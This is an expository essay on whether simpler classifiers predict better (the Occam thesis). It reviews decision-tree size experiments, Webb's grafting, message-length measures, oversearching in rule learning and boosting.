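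The theorem could be true even if the Occam thesis were always false. For example, the 200-bit classifier could be the true one in every task, while the 20-bit classifier fits all 1,000 examples but errs on 1% of fresh draws. Every error rate would be below its ceiling, but the longer classifier would predict better in every task. To derive the thesis from the theorem, we would have to add that when two classifiers fit the same data, the one with the higher ceiling usually has the higher error rate. This is a claim about the tasks and classifiers that people actually work with, and it needs experimental evidence.

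## Among decision trees that all fit the data, do smaller ones predict better?

A direct way to test the Occam thesis is to take one training set, build every decision tree that fits it perfectly, and see how accuracy on objects outside the set varies with tree size. Any two such trees fit the training data equally well in the strict sense. Murphy and Pazzani did this in 1994 for problems small enough to search completely. The smallest trees often weren't the most accurate, although on their main problem the smaller of two random trees was usually more accurate than the larger. In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper* (2007), Esmeir and Markovitch sampled fitting trees on many real data sets and found support for preferring simpler ones.

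### Every tree that fits twenty objects

Murphy and Pazzani's main problem has five yes-or-no attributes, A, B, X, Y and Z. An object is positive if X, Y and Z are all "yes", or if A and B are both "yes". This makes 11 of the 32 possible objects positive. In each of 100 trials, they picked 20 objects at random for training, used a massively parallel computer to build every tree that fit them, and tested each tree on the other 12 objects.

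They measured a tree by its number of questions, not counting its leaves. The smallest tree that classifies all 32 objects correctly has eight questions. They also excluded trees that an ordinary learning program would not build. Every question had to divide the training objects that reached it, and a branch had to end once its training objects all belonged to one class. The thirteen-node weather tree breaks the second rule, because its branch for overcast mornings contains further questions even though all four such mornings in the training set were suitable.

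Average error rose steadily from seven questions to sixteen, which fits the thesis. But trees with five questions were more accurate on average than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than trees with six. Error also fell among the very largest trees, perhaps because few trees of that size satisfied the rule about dividing the training objects.

These averages mix different training sets, and a small tree can fit only some of them. Trees in general tended to predict worse on those sets. For example, the error rate was higher when the smallest fitting tree had four questions than when it had seven. A small tree could therefore seem less accurate in the averages just because it came from an uninformative training set. To address this, Murphy and Pazzani grouped the trials by the size of the smallest tree that fit. The smallest trees still weren't the most accurate when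 they had four or six questions.

### How the smaller tree can win and the smallest lose

Murphy and Pazzani ran 1,000 more trials on the same problem to compare individual trees. When two trees that fit the data differed in size, the smaller was more likely to be the more accurate one. Its advantage grew with the difference in size, except for the largest differences, which were rare.

Overall, the smallest tree was also more likely to beat a random larger tree than to lose to it, however many more questions the larger tree had, except at those same rare extremes. But the results differed greatly between training sets. The table shows, for each size of the smallest fitting tree, which tree size was most likely to be the most accurate.

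| Questions in the smallest fitting tree | Trials out of 1,000 | Size most likely to be the most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 300 | 5 |
| 5 | 351 | 5 |
| 6 | 211 | 8 |
| 7 | 71 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |

In 599 of the 1,000 trials, the best choice was a size larger than the smallest available. When the smallest tree had six questions, a random eight-question tree beat it with probability 0.560 and tied with probability 0.208, so the smaller tree won less than a quarter of the time. When the smallest tree had seven questions, the eight-question tree won with probability 0.345 and lost with probability 0.312.

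The smallest tree can still predict best overall because no single increase in size helps everywhere. Adding one question helps if the smallest tree has four, and adding two helps if it has six, but either addition hurts if it has five. Someone who always added the same number of questions would lose in some cases what they gained in others.

The best possible accuracy at each tree size explains these jumps. A tree needs eight questions to represent the true relationship, so every smaller tree gets some of the 32 objects wrong. If a smaller tree fits the training set, all its mistakes are among the 12 test objects.

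The best tree with two, three or four questions gets three objects wrong, but the best with five gets only one wrong. One such tree tests A first. If A is "yes", it classifies the object as positive if B is "yes" and negative if B is "no". If A is "no", it classifies the object as positive only if X, Y and Z are all "yes". It misclassifies only the object for which B is "no" and everything else is "yes". A similar tree that starts with B misclassifies only the object for which A is "no" and everything else is "yes". If the training set leaves out either of these objects, which happens about 62% of the time, a five-question tree with a single mistake fits the data. This makes it hard for trees of other sizes to predict better than five-question trees, even though a tree needs eight questions to represent the true relationship.

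If the smallest fitting tree has six questions, the training set must contain both of those objects, because otherwise a five-question tree would have fitted. But every six-question tree that gets both of them right makes at least three mistakes elsewhere. Those mistakes all fall among the 12 test objects, so the tree's error rate is at least 25%. A seven-question tree can get both right with only one mistake elsewhere, and an eight-question tree with none. In these trials, a somewhat larger tree can therefore predict better than the smallest one.

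Eight questions are enough for a tree to classify every object correctly. A larger tree can also be completely correct, for instance if it has the right questions in an inefficient order, but correct trees make up a smaller share of the larger trees that fit. Murphy and Pazzani found that about 5% of fitting trees with eight questions were correct on every test object, compared with less than 1% of those with fourteen to seventeen. Trees with more than eight questions made up about 98% of all fitting trees, so a random pair usually contains two trees that are larger than necessary, and the smaller of the two tends to predict better.

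So even if a learner were given the size of the true tree, choosing a tree of that size would not always be best. When a five-question tree fit the data, it was more likely to beat a random eight-question tree that also fit than to lose to it. Most eight-question trees that fit are not the true tree, and they can be wrong in many more places than a five-question tree that is nearly right.

### Unlucky samples, small samples and other problems

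Four-question trees were still less accurate on average than five-question trees when Murphy and Pazzani excluded trials with unbalanced training sets. Such sets could have explained why small trees did badly. If nearly all the training objects happen to be negative, a tiny tree will fit them and then misclassify the positive objects in the test set. Murphy and Pazzani therefore kept only the 69 trials in which the training set had between five and eight positive objects and each attribute was "yes" for between seven and thirteen objects.

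They then made the training sets more strictly representative. They picked one of the 72 correct eight-question trees, chose two training objects for each of its leaves, or one if the leaf had only one, and then filled the remaining places at random. Seven-question trees remained substantially more accurate than six-question ones, although the researchers had expected very small trees to become rare and error perhaps to rise steadily with size. This check is the most convincing because the training sets contained evidence about every part of the true relationship.

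Another objection is that 20 objects are too few to learn a relationship that needs eight questions. Murphy and Pazzani responded by training on 31 of the 32 objects and testing on the one left out. Trees with fewer than eight questions did worse than slightly larger ones. This was to be expected, because a tree too small to classify all 32 objects correctly must get the last one wrong if it gets the other 31 right. The test shows that a tree that is too small can fit the data when only one object is left out, but it doesn't measure how well such trees predict when many objects are unseen.

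Simpler relationships were a better test of this objection. When the class depended only on A, or only on whether A and B were both "yes", the smallest trees were the most accurate, as Quinlan would have expected, but error still did not rise with every increase in size.

Murphy and Pazzani also tried a harder artificial problem, a multiplexer, in which two attributes determine which of four others gives the class. They added two irrelevant attributes and trained on 20 objects. The smallest correct tree has seven questions. Trees with four questions were on average 4% less accurate than trees with five.

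The two real data sets gave different results. The first contains 24 patients' records, classified by the type of contact lens they need, if any. The smallest fitting trees were not always the most accurate, and with 12 or 18 training objects, error fell as size increased among the larger trees. The second contains 277 objects and concerns space shuttle landings. Error rose steadily with tree size for all three sizes of training set, though Murphy and Pazzani ran only ten trials and built only the smaller trees. Two data sets are too few to show what usually happens on real tasks.

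### The size of the truth

Results on the main problem and the simpler ones together suggest that the best size for a tree depends on how complicated the true relationship is. Murphy (1995), in *An empirical analysis of the benefit of decision tree size biases*, studied this by comparing learners that prefer the smallest fitting tree with learners that prefer the largest. The paper measured the complexity of a relationship by the number of questions in the smallest tree that classifies every possible object correctly.

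Webb summarises the results as showing that a preference for simple classifiers did well when a simple one best described the target, and likewise for complex ones. This fits the no-free-lunch theorems. Murphy drew from the results a policy for cases where the typical complexity of the tasks is known. But it seldom is known, and the Occam thesis was appealing because it seemed to be useful without that knowledge.

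Murphy also asked why a preference for small trees suits the tasks people meet in practice. The reason may be partly the attributes these tasks include. The smallest trees were more accurate than the average fitting tree when Murphy added irrelevant attributes, or attributes closely correlated with the target but not needed to determine it. Irrelevant attributes probably hurt large trees most, because each one gives a large tree more ways to fit the training set by chance. A closely correlated attribute can let a very short tree classify most objects correctly.

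Both kinds of attribute are common in real data. A hospital that isn't sure what causes a disease will record many measurements that turn out not to matter, along with several that are nearly as good as a diagnosis. But in Murphy and Pazzani's main problem, all five attributes mattered and none came close to determining the class by itself. If Murphy's explanation is right, small trees may do better on real data than on that problem partly because of what people choose to record.

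Despite their results, Murphy and Pazzani had concluded that a learner should prefer simpler trees when it has no relevant knowledge about the task or the kinds of task it is likely to meet. This works if the true relationship is simple, and if it is complicated, preferring complex trees is unlikely to help, because so many of them fit the data and most are wrong. They thought that learning a complicated relationship reliably requires a reason to favour *particular* complex trees, such as knowledge of the subject or simpler concepts learned earlier.

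This advice is sensible, and it explains why evidence against the smallest tree is not evidence for large trees in general. But it doesn't show that the smallest tree predicts best. On Murphy and Pazzani's main problem, trees with one or two more questions than the smallest often predicted better than both the smallest and the largest trees. Murphy and Pazzani did not recommend the sizes in the table as a general policy, because those sizes suit one relationship. They pointed out that if that relationship were the only one to be learned, the best policy would be to ignore the data and return the correct tree.

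### Sampling trees on real data

Building every fitting tree is impossible for most real data sets because the number of possible trees grows roughly as the number of available questions raised to the power of the tree's size. Murphy and Pazzani therefore could not handle many attributes or any continuous ones. Esmeir and Markovitch considered the earlier experiments too narrow to settle the dispute, so they used several techniques to sample fitting trees for many real data sets. Smaller trees tended to be more accurate, and the correlation between size and accuracy was statistically significant on most of the data sets.

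This is the strongest experimental support for the Occam thesis among decision trees. The trees all fit their training data, so differences in fit don't distort the comparison, unlike in Schaffer's pruning experiments and Holte's comparison. It also covers real-world tasks, to which Webb restricts the thesis, and many more of them than the two Murphy and Pazzani tried.

However, smaller trees can be more accurate on average even when the smallest tree isn't the best. On Murphy and Pazzani's main problem, error rose with size from seven questions to sixteen, and nearly all the fitting trees were in that range. A random sample of those trees would show that smaller ones tend to be more accurate, even though adding a question or two to the smallest tree often improved accuracy. So the two studies can both be right. A statistically significant difference in accuracy can also be small. With enough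 sampled trees, an average difference of a tenth of a percentage point could be significant.

The result also depends on how one draws the sample. If every fitting tree is equally likely to be drawn, most of the sample will be large trees. A method that favours small trees gives more information about the sizes people use, but the sample then reflects the method's bias as well as the data. Using several sampling methods, as Esmeir and Markovitch did, is a good safeguard against a result that only one of them produces.

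### Counting bits instead of questions

Some defenders of Occam's razor think the negative results come from measuring size badly. In *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction* (2001), Needham and Dowe argued that the critics should have measured message length instead of counting nodes, and reported that they found support for the razor when they used message length.

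A tree's message length is the number of bits needed to state the tree plus the number needed to state the training labels to someone who already has the tree. Two trees with the same number of questions can have different message lengths. *Decision Trees / Classification Trees*, a teaching page from Monash University, gives a code in which deeper questions take fewer bits, because the questions above them have already used up some of the attributes. With three yes-or-no attributes, the first question takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, a question one level down takes 1 bit, and a question two levels down takes none. Naming the attributes in a tree with three questions and four leaves therefore takes about 2.6 bits if the questions lie along a single path, and about 3.6 bits if one question is at the top and one is on each branch.

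The number of bits needed for the labels can also differ between trees that make no training errors, because in this method each leaf gives a probability for every class. Suppose the code starts by treating two classes as equally likely at each leaf, and adjusts the probabilities after each object. Then *n* objects of the same class at one leaf take log₂(*n* + 1) bits. Twelve such objects take 3.7 bits at a single leaf, but 7.0 bits if they are spread evenly over three leaves. The message is therefore shorter when each leaf holds many objects, as well as when the tree itself is short. If message length predicts accuracy better than the number of questions does, the number of objects at each leaf may be part of the reason.

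Needham and Dowe's reply is legitimate, because the thesis needs some measure of simplicity and a defender need not count nodes. But it doesn't affect Murphy and Pazzani's result about the number of questions, which is close to the measure Webb had in mind. It also makes the thesis harder to test. Dowe (2010), in *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models, Statistical Consistency, Invariance and Uniqueness*, says that some published criticisms of message length or the razor arose only because the codes used were inefficient, and that one needs a reliable code before looking for the shortest message. That is fair only if one can tell which codes are reliable before seeing the results.

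Golea, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Generalization in decision trees and DNF*, also argue that the number of leaves can be a poor measure of complexity, and they take account of how the training objects are spread among the leaves. If a tree has *N* leaves and leaf *i* receives a share *P*ᵢ of the training objects, its effective number of leaves is

*N* × (1 − the sum of (*P*ᵢ − 1/*N*)² over all the leaves).

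Suppose one leaf of a ten-leaf tree receives 91% of the training objects and the other nine receive 1% each. This tree has only 2.7 effective leaves, while a tree with five leaves that each receive 20% has five effective leaves. The ten-leaf tree is larger but simpler on this measure, because a very small tree could classify most objects the same way.

Golea and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of trees that fit the data, and this limit rises with a tree's effective number of leaves. They justify the need for such a measure by citing the finding that error doesn't always rise with tree size. Their theorem may explain why a larger tree might predict well, but like the learning theorems, it gives only an upper limit on error.

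### The pairs a learner meets

A learning program like ID3 picks one question at a time and ends up with a fairly small tree. It usually doesn't find the smallest tree that fits, because doing so is NP-complete, as Hosu (2025) notes in *AnyDTree*, and can take too long on large data sets. The alternatives worth considering are usually a little larger or smaller than that tree, and the program rarely has to choose between two trees drawn at random from all those that fit.

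The random comparisons are least informative about such pairs. In Murphy and Pazzani's trials, the smaller tree's advantage was weakest when the two trees were close in size, and it came largely from pairs in which both trees were bigger than the true tree. A program that looks for small trees may well return one that is smaller than the true tree, in which case adding a question or two could help.

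*Anytime Learning of Decision Trees* (Esmeir and Markovitch, 2007) describes a learner that uses extra computing time to search for smaller trees. For each question it could ask next, it samples fitting trees that could follow, estimates how small such a tree could be, and picks the question with the smallest estimate. For several hard relationships, it produced significantly better trees when it had more time. This suggests that searching harder for small trees can help, at least when choosing one question at a time produces a poor tree. But it doesn't show that the smallest possible tree would be better still.

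Comparing randomly chosen trees also ignores differences among trees of the same size. An average eight-question tree may predict worse than an average five-question one, but if the data give some reason to add particular questions, the resulting tree could be much better than the average for its size. Murphy and Pazzani's experiments could not test additions that separate off regions without any training objects, because every question had to divide the training objects that reached it. Webb's experiment, called grafting, made such additions.

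## Can a tree predict better after it has been made more complex?

In the 1996 paper that named the Occam thesis, Webb took trees built by C4.5, added branches where there were no training objects, and compared both versions on new objects. The larger trees predicted slightly better on most data sets, although they gave every training object the same class as the originals. How strongly this result counts against the thesis depends on how Webb chose the branches.

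### Empty space inside a leaf

C4.5 can split on a numeric attribute by testing whether its value is at most some cut-off. Each leaf then covers a block of possible objects, but the training objects may occupy only a small part of it. C4.5 assigns the leaf's class to the whole block without evaluating the evidence about the rest.

Webb illustrates this with two numerical attributes, A and B, and ten training objects. The three positive objects have an A of 5 or less, and the seven negative ones have a higher A. C4.5 splits once, on whether A is at most 5, which gives a tree of three nodes. This tree classifies a new object with A = 2 and B = 9 as positive, even though no training object with an A of 5 or less has a B above 5.

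Webb judges such an object by the similarity assumption, which holds that similar objects probably belong to the same class. The new object has a low A, like the three positive objects, and a high B, like five of the training objects, all of them negative. If either resemblance might matter and we know nothing else, the object is more likely to be negative, because it resembles more negative objects than positive ones. An object with a low A and a B below 1 does not have these conflicting resemblances, and Webb considers C4.5's positive classification of it probably correct.

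Many learning programs measure similarity as a distance, which requires someone to decide whether five years of age is a bigger difference than an inch of height. Webb instead treats two objects as similar if they fall on the same side of a cut, and uses the training labels to check whether objects similar in this way tend to share a class. Some similarities are too broad to help predict class. For example, all objects are alike in being possible objects, but if three in ten are positive, two picked at random share a class only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²).

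### How grafting works

Webb's program, C4.5X, takes each leaf of a finished tree in turn and does the following:

1. For each numerical attribute, it compares the values that an object could have and still reach the leaf with the values that the training objects at the leaf actually have. This shows which stretches are empty.
2. It considers cuts in the empty stretches, using values that occur elsewhere in the training set.
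3. For each cut, it goes back to every question on the path to the leaf. Among the training objects that reached that question, it counts those on the empty side of the cut that are also within the leaf's limits for the attribute. If there are *T* of them and *P* belong to some class, the support for giving the empty region that class is (*P* + 1)/(*T* + 2).
4. It uses the same formula to calculate the support for the leaf's own class from the training objects at the leaf. If another class has the most support, it adds a question at the cut. Objects on the empty side go to a new leaf with the better-supported class, and the others go to the old leaf.

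The formula allows for small numbers. In the two-attribute example, all three objects with a low A are positive and all five with a high B are negative, so the raw share is 100% in both cases. With a cut at B = 5, the formula gives:

- support for "positive" = (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.80
- support for "negative" = (5 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.86

So the program adds a question about B, and the tree grows from three nodes to five. If only three negative objects had a B above 5, both figures would be 0.80 and the tree would not change.

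C4.5X adds at most one branch per leaf. Each branch changes the predicted class of some possible objects, but not of any training object, because none falls in the new leaf.

The same formula would reject the larger of the two weather trees. All four overcast mornings were suitable, which gives "suitable" a support of 5/6, or 0.83. The best case for calling cool, windless ones "unsuitable" is that one of the four cool mornings was, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. (C4.5X itself handles only numerical attributes, so it couldn't have considered this branch.)

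### Thirteen data sets

Webb used all eleven public data sets with numerical attributes that were already on hand at Deakin University, most of them medical, and later added two more. Webb split each data set at random 100 times, with 80% of the objects for training and 20% for testing. C4.5 produces both an unpruned and a pruned tree, and C4.5X enlarged both, so the 13 data sets gave 26 comparisons.

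Grafting increased the number of nodes by about half. Average accuracy rose significantly in 15 of the 26 comparisons and fell significantly in two.

| Data set | Tree | Nodes before | Nodes after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | unpruned | 164.8 | 238.8 | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Pima diabetes | pruned | 112.0 | 163.9 | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Cleveland heart disease | unpruned | 66.7 | 100.2 | 72.8% | 74.4% |
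| Glass type | pruned | 36.6 | 61.0 | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| Hypothyroid | unpruned | 29.4 | 47.5 | 99.51% | 99.46% |

The gains are small. The largest is 1.6 percentage points, for Cleveland heart disease, and the average is about 0.7 points for unpruned trees and 0.4 for pruned ones. Each Pima test set has about 154 patients, so a gain of 1.1 points means classifying fewer than two more patients correctly.

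One reason is that grafting affects only regions without training objects, and new objects from the same source seldom fall there. For example, if the two unpruned Pima trees gave different predictions for 5% of the test patients, the larger tree would have to classify 61% of those patients correctly to gain 1.1 percentage points in overall accuracy.

The significance tests probably overstate how certain these gains are. They treat the 100 splits as independent, but the splits reuse the same objects. Each data set also counts twice, and three of the thirteen contain the same 3,772 records with different classes to predict. But the general pattern doesn't depend on the tests. Grafted trees had the higher average accuracy on 12 of the 13 data sets, whether pruned or not. Without the three overlapping data sets, they did so on all ten that remain, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand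 times.

Webb reports average accuracy, whereas the thesis is about which classifier wins more often. If the differences follow a bell curve, the test statistic for the unpruned Pima trees suggests that the larger tree won on about four splits in five. On a data set of iris flowers, the larger tree correctly classified an average of about 0.1 more flowers per test set of 30, and most splits must have been ties. The larger tree could have won "more often than not" on that data set only if we ignore the ties.

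Both significant losses were on the hypothyroid data. To find out why, Webb also tested grafting on the other two data sets that share its records. Grafting brought a tiny but significant gain on one and no clear change on the other, so the losses remained unexplained. In 1998 Webb reported that the way C4.5 handles missing values had caused a serious fault in the grafting programs on some data with missing values. About 6% of the hypothyroid values are missing, so this fault may have contributed to the losses, although grafting helped on a hepatitis data set with the same proportion missing.

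### Pruning, then grafting

Grafting looks like the reverse of pruning, but the Pima results suggest otherwise. The original unpruned trees had 164.8 nodes on average and were 70.2% accurate. After pruning and then grafting, they had 163.9 nodes and were 72.8% accurate. The trees ended up almost the same size as before but 2.6 points more accurate, so which nodes a tree has clearly matters as well as how many. (This isn't a strictly matched comparison, because pruning can change how a tree classifies its training objects.)

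Webb (1997), in *Decision Tree Grafting*, explains that pruning judges a branch by the training objects that reach it, while grafting also uses objects from other parts of the tree. Using both pruning and grafting gave the best general accuracy.

Webb's 1996 rule that grafting may not change the class a tree assigns to any training object made for a clean test of the thesis, but it also limited what grafting could do. Suppose the two-attribute example had an eleventh object, a negative one with A = 2 and B = 9. It would be further evidence that objects with a low A and a high B are negative. But Webb points out that C4.5X could no longer change the region's class, because that would change the tree's answer for the new object. Webb says in *Decision tree grafting* that later versions were meant for practical use and let new branches correct training objects that the original tree got wrong.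 Results from those versions therefore don't test the thesis on its strict reading.

*Decision Tree Grafting from the All Tests but One Partition* (Webb, 1999) presents a method that considers, for each leaf, only the training objects that fail at most one of the tests on the path there. If the path has three tests, an object must pass at least two of them to count as evidence. This method reduced errors as much as the original grafting method did, with far less computing time and much smaller trees. Many of the branches that the original method added were therefore probably unnecessary.

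The 1999 paper also changed the explanation of why grafting works. A common argument against large trees is that they have high variance, meaning that their predictions depend heavily on which objects happened to be in the training set. In 1996 Webb accepted that grafting increases variance, but thought that a larger fall in systematic error made up for it. Webb's 1999 analysis of the errors showed that the original method had worked mainly by reducing variance. This makes sense if a leaf with few training objects had previously determined the class of a large empty region, and grafting brought in evidence from more objects.

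### Does this refute the Occam thesis?

Webb considers the results strong evidence against the thesis. Both trees in each pair are plausible, they agree on every training object, and the tasks are real. Someone who used the thesis to choose between them would usually have chosen the tree with the lower average accuracy. Webb adds that it is hard to see how to restate the thesis so that it fits these results and still gives useful guidance.

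Measuring size in bits, as *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction* recommends, wouldn't help here. A branch for an empty region takes extra bits to describe and saves none on the training labels, so the smaller tree also has the shorter message. Webb notes that the usual description-length methods would never add such a branch.

A defender of the thesis can reply that the trees differed in more than size. C4.5X added a branch only when the training data supported the new class better than the old one. The larger tree may have predicted better because of that support, which wouldn't show that simplicity is no guide to accuracy. Webb describes the aim as showing that a simpler classifier isn't more accurate "all other things being equal", but the two trees in each pair did not have equal evidence for their predictions in the regions where they disagreed.

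The two weather trees have the opposite problem, because the evidence was against the larger tree's extra branch. To isolate the effect of size, we would need pairs with balanced evidence about the region where the trees disagree, such as three positive objects and three negative ones. C4.5X doesn't change the tree in that case, so we can't learn from Webb's experiment which tree would have predicted better.

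Webb's study also lacks a comparison with branches added for no good reason. The closest comparison is a 1989 study by Holte and two colleagues, which Webb summarises. They took rules that covered few training objects and narrowed them to exclude regions that contained no training objects. This often reduced errors among the new objects that the rules still covered, but the classifiers made more errors overall. Narrowing a rule leaves the excluded objects to some other rule, which may do worse. Webb's method instead checks which class has more support in the region before changing anything. Webb says the results don't justify "complexity for its own sake".

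The defender's reply seems right about pairs of trees in general. Esmeir and Markovitch found that among sampled trees that fit the data, smaller ones tended to be more accurate. This is compatible with Webb's result, because few of the larger trees in such a sample would be larger because of well-supported grafts. But the reply doesn't justify using the thesis as a reason to stop growing a tree once it fits. In Webb's experiment, stopping there usually made the tree slightly less accurate than it could have been, and the training set already contained the evidence needed to improve it.

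So when choosing by similarity and choosing by size would give different trees, Webb's results support choosing by similarity. They don't show that size is useless once we have taken similarity into account. Testing that would require comparing trees that differ in size but have equal support from similar objects.

### Generality, and why the razor seems to work

Webb had already proposed generality as an alternative to size in 1994. One rule is more general than another if it covers everything the other does and more. For instance, "positive if aged 20 to 60" is more general than "positive if aged 30 to 50". Lengthening a rule can make it less general, as adding "and smokes" does, or more general, as adding "or smokes" does.

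Webb argued that when two classifiers cover the same training objects, the more general one is more likely to misclassify a new object, other things being equal. Webb called this the theorem of decreasing inductive power. In tests on a range of public data sets, generality predicted accuracy more consistently than size did. But Webb later acknowledged that choosing the simplest available classifier might still be the best policy.

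Webb and Brain (2006), in *Generality is Predictive of Prediction Accuracy*, give a more careful version. They compare each rule with a default rule, which puts every object in the class the rule predicts. Suppose 35% of all patients have diabetes, so the default rule is right 35% of the time, and two rules for predicting diabetes are each right for 90% of the training patients they cover. Webb and Brain expect the more general rule's accuracy on new patients to be closer to 35% than the more specific rule's, and further from 90%.

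This is useful for judging a single rule but not a particular graft, because a graft makes the old leaf's class less general and the new leaf's class more general. To know whether a graft will help, we still need the evidence about the disputed region.

Webb suggests that programs that prefer small classifiers work so well because size, though it doesn't matter in itself, usually goes along with qualities that do, such as generality or prior probability. The link with generality can't be the same for all rules, because removing a condition joined by "and" makes a rule more general, while removing one joined by "or" makes it less general. Prior probability is a more promising explanation, given how people choose which attributes to record. Webb also points out that these programs' success doesn't show that they need the razor, because nobody had shown that they wouldn't do even better without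 it. C4.5, one of these programs, usually did slightly better when Webb added branches that the razor would have excluded.

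## Does complexity cause overfitting, or does trying many classifiers?

Despite Webb's results, complicated classifiers often do well on the training set and badly on new objects. In the late 1990s Domingos attributed this to the number of classifiers tried, not to complexity itself. A learner has usually tried many classifiers by the time it settles on a complicated one, and the best of many can fit the training set well by luck.

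### The luckiest of a hundred

Suppose a training set has 20 objects labelled by coin flips, so that no classifier can really predict the labels. A single classifier, fixed in advance, gets 15 or more of them right with a probability of about 0.02. If a learner instead tries 100 classifiers with independent scores and keeps the best, the probability that the winner gets 15 or more right is

1 − (1 − 0.0207)^100 = 0.88.

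| Classifiers tried | Chance that the best gets at least 15 of 20 right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% |

The winner will still classify only half of all new objects correctly. The calculation is the same whether all 100 classifiers are trees with one question or trees with a thousand nodes.

In practice, though, learners that consider larger classifiers tend to try more of them, because there are more to try. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 40 rules with a single condition, 9,120 with three and almost 500,000 with five. Zahálka and Zelezný (2011), in *An Experimental Test of Occam's Razor in Classification*, summarise Domingos's view that complexity is only a confounding factor. On this view, complexity usually rises with the number of classifiers a learner tests, but only that number creates the risk of overfitting.

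Learning theorems for a set of classifiers fixed in advance count every classifier in the set, including those the learner never tries. Domingos (2000) objects in *Beyond Occam's Razor* that complexity penalties also assume an exhaustive search, and so penalise large sets too heavily.

Domingos proposed instead to estimate a classifier's error from the search that led to it. *A Process-Oriented Heuristic for Model Selection* (Domingos, 1998) built this into CN2, a rule-learning program, and the new version was more accurate than the standard one on a large majority of data sets. *Process-Oriented Estimation of Generalization Error* (Domingos, 1999) removed some artificial assumptions from the method and got equally accurate results. But the first version also produced simpler models than standard CN2, and the second produced smaller ones still, so a supporter of the Occam thesis could cite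 the same results.

### When a wider search finds worse rules

Quinlan made the remark about small trees that Webb turned into the Occam thesis. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) later reported, in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, that searching more extensively for rules lowered accuracy on many of the real tasks they studied.

The usual way to control how far such a search goes is beam search, which Harris, Panangadan and Prasanna describe in *GPU-Accelerated Parameter Optimization for Classification Rule Learning*. The learner starts with a rule that covers every object and adds conditions one at a time. At each length, it keeps the best *b* rules and tries adding every possible condition to each. It follows a single path if *b* is 1 and tests every rule if *b* is unlimited.

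Quinlan and Cameron-Jones suspected that any training set contains "fluke theories", which fit the data well but predict badly, and that a wider search is more likely to find them. They scored rules with the formula that Webb used for grafting, which is (*p* + 1)/(*p* + *n* + 2) for a positive-class rule that covers *p* positive and *n* negative training objects. Compare two rules:

- A sound rule covers 100 objects, 90 of them positive, and scores 91/102, or 0.89.
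- A worthless rule covers ten objects that all happen to be positive, and scores 11/12, or 0.92.

The learner prefers the worthless rule if it finds it. When half of all objects are positive, a worthless rule that covers ten objects has about a one in a thousand chance of scoring this well. If the rules' scores are independent, a learner that tests 100 of them has a 9% chance of finding such a fluke, and one that tests 10,000 is almost certain to.

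Some extra search can still help. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed starting with a narrow search and widening it until two rounds in a row produce no better rule. This was often more accurate than the narrowest search or a moderately wide one.

Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, repeated the comparison on 22 data sets with nine scoring formulas, and included a search of all possible rules. Whether more search hurt accuracy depended on the formula. As search increased, accuracy rose steadily with the odds ratio and fell steadily with the relative cost measure, in both cases by less than two percentage points.

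The results don't fully fit the fluke explanation. Precision, *p*/(*p* + *n*), was one of the formulas that gained from more search, yet it should be the most prone to flukes, because it gives a perfect score to a rule that covers one positive object and nothing else. Janssen and Fürnkranz point out that a formula is used both to judge finished rules and to choose which unfinished ones to extend. A formula that is bad at choosing may do better when the learner tests every rule and doesn't need to choose which ones to extend.

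They also tried learning only one rule per class, plus a default class. With precision as the formula, the exhaustive search raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.6%, while complexity also rose, from an average of 6.8 conditions to 9.6.

Harris and colleagues studied the width of the search and the length of the rules separately, on 1,000 artificial data sets. Their standard learner used a search width *b* of 5 and no cap on rule length. They used cross-validation to adjust one or more settings and compared the precision of the resulting rules on new data.

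| What cross-validation adjusted | Better than standard | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the search | 419 | 403 | 178 |
| Width, and preference for rules that cover many objects | 511 | 416 | 73 |
| Maximum length of a rule | 275 | 391 | 334 |

Adjusting the width alone made no significant difference, but adjusting it together with the preference for widely applicable rules helped. That makes sense if the danger is rules that fit by luck, since a rule that covers many objects is less likely to do so. Capping the length made the results worse, even though no rule built into the data had more than six conditions. Harris and colleagues say that either a cap is harmful or cross-validation has trouble finding the right one.

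### Trying to separate size from the number of tests

Zahálka and Zelezný tested Domingos's explanation on 30 public data sets. They used polynomial classifiers, which choose an object's class based on the value of a polynomial in its attributes. The results supported Domingos at the 0.05 significance level. Zahálka and Zelezný concluded that these results refute the claim that the simpler of two classifiers with the same training error is likely to predict better. But they also warned that separating a model's complexity from the number of models tested is problematic.

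The warning matters because Domingos's explanation claims both that the number of tests affects overfitting and that complexity has no effect of its own. An experiment of this kind can support the first claim, but statistical significance is a poor tool for showing that an effect is absent, as the second claim requires.

Polynomials also show how hard it is to say what counts as a test. With ten attributes, a polynomial of degree one has 11 coefficients and one of degree three has 286. A program can calculate the best coefficients without trying polynomials one by one. If we count that whole calculation as a single test, then a learner that stores the training labels in a table has also tested only one classifier, even though it overfits as badly as possible. If we instead count every polynomial the program could have chosen, the number of tests depends on the number of coefficients, which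 is a measure of complexity.

So the explanation works best for learners that try candidates one at a time, such as rule learners. For other learners, the number of classifiers tried has to mean something like the number of different labellings the learner could have fitted, which is close to a measure of capacity.

### Boosting

Boosting causes trouble for both explanations, since it uses more tests and produces a larger classifier, but often predicts better as a result. Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, describe how the best-known version, AdaBoost, works:

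1. It gives every training object the same weight and trains a small classifier, such as a tree.
2. It gives the classifier a vote, which is larger if the classifier makes fewer weighted errors.
3. It raises the weights of the objects the classifier got wrong, trains another one on the reweighted objects, and repeats.
4. The final classifier gives each object the class that wins the weighted vote.

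The vote after 50 rounds and the vote after 500 may both classify every training object correctly, which makes them a strictly matched pair, and the much larger one is often more accurate on new objects. (In a few cases, the error on new objects rises slightly after an extremely large number of rounds.)

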